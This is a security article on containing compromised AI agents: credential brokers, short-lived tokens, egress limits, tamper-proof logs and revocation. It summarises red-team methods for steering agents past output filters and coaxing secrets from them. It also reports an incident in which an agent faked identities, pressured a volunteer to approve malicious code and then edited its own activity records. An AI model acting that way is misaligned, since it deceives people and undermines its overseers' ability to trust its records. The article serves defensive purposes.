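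### Why stolen keys stay useful

A service that uses API keys or bearer tokens accepts them from anyone who presents them. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards institute NIST, explains that such credentials do not prove who is using them, and that API keys often give broad access to a service. The identity company Okta argues that the harm to each victim of the March compromise of LiteLLM depended largely on whether the victim revoked the stolen tokens before the attackers used them, and whether the tokens worked from the attackers' own machines.

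If a company's tokens expire quickly, a stolen one stops working even if nobody notices the theft. The company can also use a standard called DPoP to bind a token to a private key held by the program that requested it. The program signs each request with that key, and the service rejects the token without a matching signature.

Binding works less well when the process itself is compromised. Hostile code can copy the private key if the key is in the process's memory. If a security chip holds the key, the code may still be able to use the chip to produce signatures. But the attacker then has to work through the compromised machine, where a firewall can restrict them.

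### Credential brokers

A credential broker is a service outside the agent process that holds long-lived keys and lets the agent use them without seeing them. Anthropic uses one in its hosted agent service, where the agent calls a tool through a proxy and presents a token tied to its session. The proxy then makes the real call with a credential from a vault that the sandbox cannot reach.

Docker puts a placeholder in the sandbox where a program expects to find the key. Its proxy adds the real key only to encrypted requests to a declared service, and forwards unencrypted requests without it. The proxy does not remove credentials that the program supplies itself, so hostile code could still send data out through an attacker's own account at an approved service.

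Some tools need to hold a token themselves, so other brokers issue temporary ones. In an example from *5 Infrastructure Controls for Securing AI Agents* (Munirathnam, 2026), the harness requests access for a particular user and task. The broker returns a token that expires after five minutes and permits only the necessary actions on one repository. The harness revokes the token as soon as the task ends.

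Anthropic warns against relying only on narrowly scoped tokens, because the developer has to assume that the model can't do much with limited access, and models keep improving. It prefers to keep the tokens out of the sandbox. But tokens kept outside it also need a narrow scope, because hostile code can use them through the proxy.

### Separate identities and temporary rights

People often let agents use their personal passwords or keys. NIST advises against this because nobody can then tell whether the person or the agent took an action. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) recommends a dedicated identity for each agent, with a named person responsible for it. The agent keeps the same identity across tasks, but any extra rights it needs for a task expire when the task ends. Keeping one identity per agent is easier to manage than creating a new one for every task, and it still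 lets a company disable one agent without stopping the others.

Government agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK give similar advice in joint guidance, which CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced on 1 May. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) recommends a registry of approved agents and credentials that expire when a job is complete. Any agent or key missing from the registry should get no access.

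In May 2026, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit neither tracked which keys and tokens an agent held nor revoked them between tasks in a session, as Microsoft acknowledged in its *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*. In Microsoft's example, an agent receives an email token for one task and keeps it during the next, which doesn't involve email. An attacker who compromises the agent during the second task also gains access to email.

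Microsoft suggested limiting the tools available for each task and using short-lived credentials from an external secrets manager. Limiting tools can stop a misled model from sending an email during a task that doesn't need email, but only the short-lived credentials help against a poisoned package. Microsoft listed automatic revocation as planned work.

### Denying outbound connections by default

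An attacker who controls a process usually needs a network connection to send stolen data out or give further commands. Default-deny egress control blocks every outside address except those on an approved list. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* describes a four-level scale from the NCSC, which runs from unrestricted network access at the lowest level to no outside connection at the highest, where the agent uses a model on the company's own machines.

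NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's systems to test them, found that strict, properly enforced network limits slowed its attacks and made them less reliable. The testers could not connect directly to the agent's machine and had to do everything through the agent. They had to keep the agent on course, get past filters on its output, and restart sessions when it began to refuse. These findings come from NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, which Munirathnam dates to July 2026. It mostly covers agents that people use through a chat window.

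The limits did not keep secrets safe, however, because testers who could not send credentials over the network could often persuade the agent to reveal them in the chat. They found tokens in environment variables, code repositories, settings files and the shell's command history. NVIDIA therefore recommends keeping persistent secrets out of the agent's reach.

NVIDIA's account is useful because it comes from people who tried to get past the controls, but it includes no success rates or times. NVIDIA also develops OpenShell, one of the sandboxes it recommends. The delays arose partly because the testers had to persuade a model, which a poisoned package doesn't need to do. Network limits would still make it harder for such a package to send data out, unless it could send the data through an approved service.

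Companies also have to turn the limits on. Pluto Security's *Securing Claude Managed Agents* found that the network controls in Anthropic's hosted service worked in testing, but that the default setting allowed full outbound internet access.

### The example company with long-lived keys

Suppose the example company keeps two credentials in the environment of its agent process: a token that can read and change all its repositories, and a key to its cloud account. Neither expires. At 9:00 on Monday the harness loads a poisoned package, which sends both credentials to the attacker's server. The company discovers the compromise at 9:00 on Wednesday and finishes replacing the credentials at 13:00 that day.

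The attacker has had access for 52 hours. They could use both credentials from their own machine, so shutting down the agent on Wednesday morning would not have stopped them. If the cloud key could create other credentials, replacing it may not stop them either.

### The same company with a brokered token

Suppose a broker on another machine holds the long-lived credentials. When the agent has to fix a bug in one repository, the broker issues a token for that repository which expires after 15 minutes. The task doesn't need the cloud account, so the broker refuses any request for access to it. A firewall allows connections only to the repository host, the model provider and the broker.

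The poisoned package finds a single token, which works until 9:15. But the harness must be able to request new tokens, and hostile code in the harness can do the same. If the broker renews tokens on request, the attacker could obtain 208 in a row and keep access to the repository for the same 52 hours.

To prevent this, the broker should issue a token only for a task that someone outside the process has started, for example by assigning a bug to the agent, and should not renew it. If the agent handles eight tasks a day, the attacker has up to two hours of access a day. If the tasks involve different repositories, the attacker reaches each of them in turn.

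| | Long-lived keys in the environment | Brokered 15-minute token |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | All repositories | One repository per task |
| Cloud account | Everything the key permits | No access |
| Where the credentials work | Any machine | Any machine, but the firewall makes the token harder to send out |
| How long | 52 hours | 15 minutes per task, or 52 hours if the broker renews on request |
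| After the agent stops | Until the company replaces the keys | At most 15 minutes |
| Files the process can read | Exposed | Exposed, but harder to send out |

### Misuse of permitted access

A token that expires after fifteen minutes still gives hostile code enough time to copy an ordinary repository and make a harmful change to it. Both could take only seconds, and the change would remain after the token expired.

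Short-lived credentials help most against attackers who collect them first and use them later. In the October LiteLLM attack, someone was testing stolen Amazon credentials about four and a half hours after the upload. Most 15-minute tokens would have expired by then. But an attacker who expects short-lived tokens can write malware that uses them immediately.

The company can also limit what the token permits. It could let the agent propose changes on a separate branch, and require a person to approve them before they reach the main code. The joint guidance recommends human approval for high-impact actions, with the system's designers or operators deciding which actions need it. But reviewers can miss a well-disguised change, and requiring approval doesn't stop hostile code from reading the repository.

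### Logs the agent cannot change

To find out what an attacker did, investigators need records that the attacker could not alter. The agencies recommend running agents without write access to logs and having a person review any request to delete log entries. According to Turner, the NCSC wants companies to keep the agent's transcripts and records of access, proxy activity and network traffic, and to make all these records unchangeable where possible.

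Some of these records are less reliable than others after a compromise. Hostile code in the harness can falsify the transcript, because the harness writes it. Anthropic keeps the harness of its hosted service apart from the sandbox and records each run in an append-only log. That protects earlier entries from code in the sandbox, but the log is still accurate only if the harness reports events accurately. The broker and the firewall keep their own lists of issued tokens and connections, without relying on the agent process to report them.

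An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute shows why independent records are useful, although hostile code did not cause it. Scientific American reports that an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 created fake identities and pressured a volunteer on a real software project to approve malicious code. When someone challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The institute declared a security incident after general monitoring detected unusual network traffic.

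Separate records can still be misleading. The agencies describe a hypothetical case in which an attacker uses a purchasing agent's broad rights to approve payments. The audit log looks legitimate because the payments carry a trusted agent's identity. To notice the problem, someone would have to compare the payments with the tasks the agent had received.

### Alerts that can stop a run

At OpenAI in July, agents read 956 secrets in the hours between an alert and the first attempts to stop their runs. The agencies recommend monitoring that can pause an agent as well as raise an alert, and rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

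The NCSC says organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent. Turner explains that this may require stopping the agent, cutting off its network access and disconnecting it from the model. Disconnecting the model is not enough if the process is compromised, because the attacker's code can run without the model. A broker can also limit the attacker by refusing new tokens, which ends access through the example company's tokens within 15 minutes.

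False alarms make automatic stops disruptive for some companies. Pausing a coding task for ten minutes does little harm if the agent can resume where it left off, but pausing a customer service agent leaves customers waiting. A company could let alerts automatically pause an agent or withhold new tokens, and leave slower and more disruptive steps, such as rebuilding a machine, to a person. The NCSC suggests running early experiments during office hours, when staff can intervene.

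### Revoking secrets and rebuilding

Staff should first isolate the process and, if possible, save a copy for investigators. They can then revoke the old credentials straight away, but should put new ones only in a clean environment, because any hostile code still running can steal those too.

Staff should revoke every secret the process could have reached, including those with no record of misuse, and look for accounts and keys the attacker may have created. A broker's records make it easier to list the secrets. Microsoft's toolkit, as it stood in May, did not track what each agent held, so a company using it would have had to compile the list another way. Staff also have to confirm that each old key no longer works. The October attack on LiteLLM began with a key that staff had marked for revocation but never revoked.

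Some services check a token's signature and expiry date without contacting the system that issued it. They may keep accepting a revoked token until it expires, which is another reason to keep lifetimes short.

The company can then rebuild the agent's environment from a copy made before the compromise, excluding the poisoned package. It should also check the agent's saved memory and instruction files. NVIDIA's testers could change both by asking the agent to edit them, so restoring recent copies could bring back the attacker's instructions. The *Agentic AI addendum introduction* from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency calls for a way to return a system to its last known safe state, and warns that old agent resources can leave access open if they are not removed.

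Rebuilding cannot recover stolen data or undo changes to other systems. Staff at the example company would have to review every code change made under the agent's identity since Monday morning. If the agent had shared a developer's account, they would have to review all of that developer's changes too.

The agencies advise organisations to test these procedures in advance. Munirathnam suggests running tests with every release, for example to confirm that the agent cannot reach an unapproved host and that its environment contains no secrets.

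### What these measures cost

The clearest drawback of containment is that the agent can do less. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a design that keeps the model and repository tokens outside the agent's container. GitHub calls this a "fundamental trade-off between security and utility", because coding agents need broad access to compilers, scripts and repositories. The joint guidance is stricter and says organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that would exclude an agent with write access to a company's main product.

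Short-lived tokens also cause delays. A 20-minute build or test will outlast a 15-minute token, so the agent may be unable to submit its work. The company could use a longer lifetime, which gives an attacker more time, or have the broker issue a second token once the build or test finishes. If the broker fails, every agent that depends on it has to stop.

Someone also has to maintain the permissions, the approved addresses and the registry of agents. The agencies warn that agent logs are often so large and repetitive that useful information is hard to find. NIST also warns that too many approval requests lead people to click "allow" without thinking.

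The broker can become the most valuable target, because it holds the keys for many agents. Anthropic plans for attacks on an agent's proxy. LiteLLM's gateway is a broker for model keys, and the October malware targeted the keys in its database. A company that moves its secrets into a broker therefore needs to limit the broker's dependencies and check them carefully.

Published guidance is of limited help in deciding how much of this is worth doing. The NCSC's advice, published on 20 August, is interim, and formal guidance will replace it. In the US, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a NIST project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. NIST is still collecting comments and plans to publish more detailed material. Neither NIST's post nor the joint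 guidance includes measurements of how much damage any particular control prevents.

Some of the damage is easy to prevent, however. In the example, removing the unused cloud key protected the whole cloud account with almost no effect on the agent's work. A company can remove credentials that no current task needs before it builds a broker or reviews thousands of log entries.
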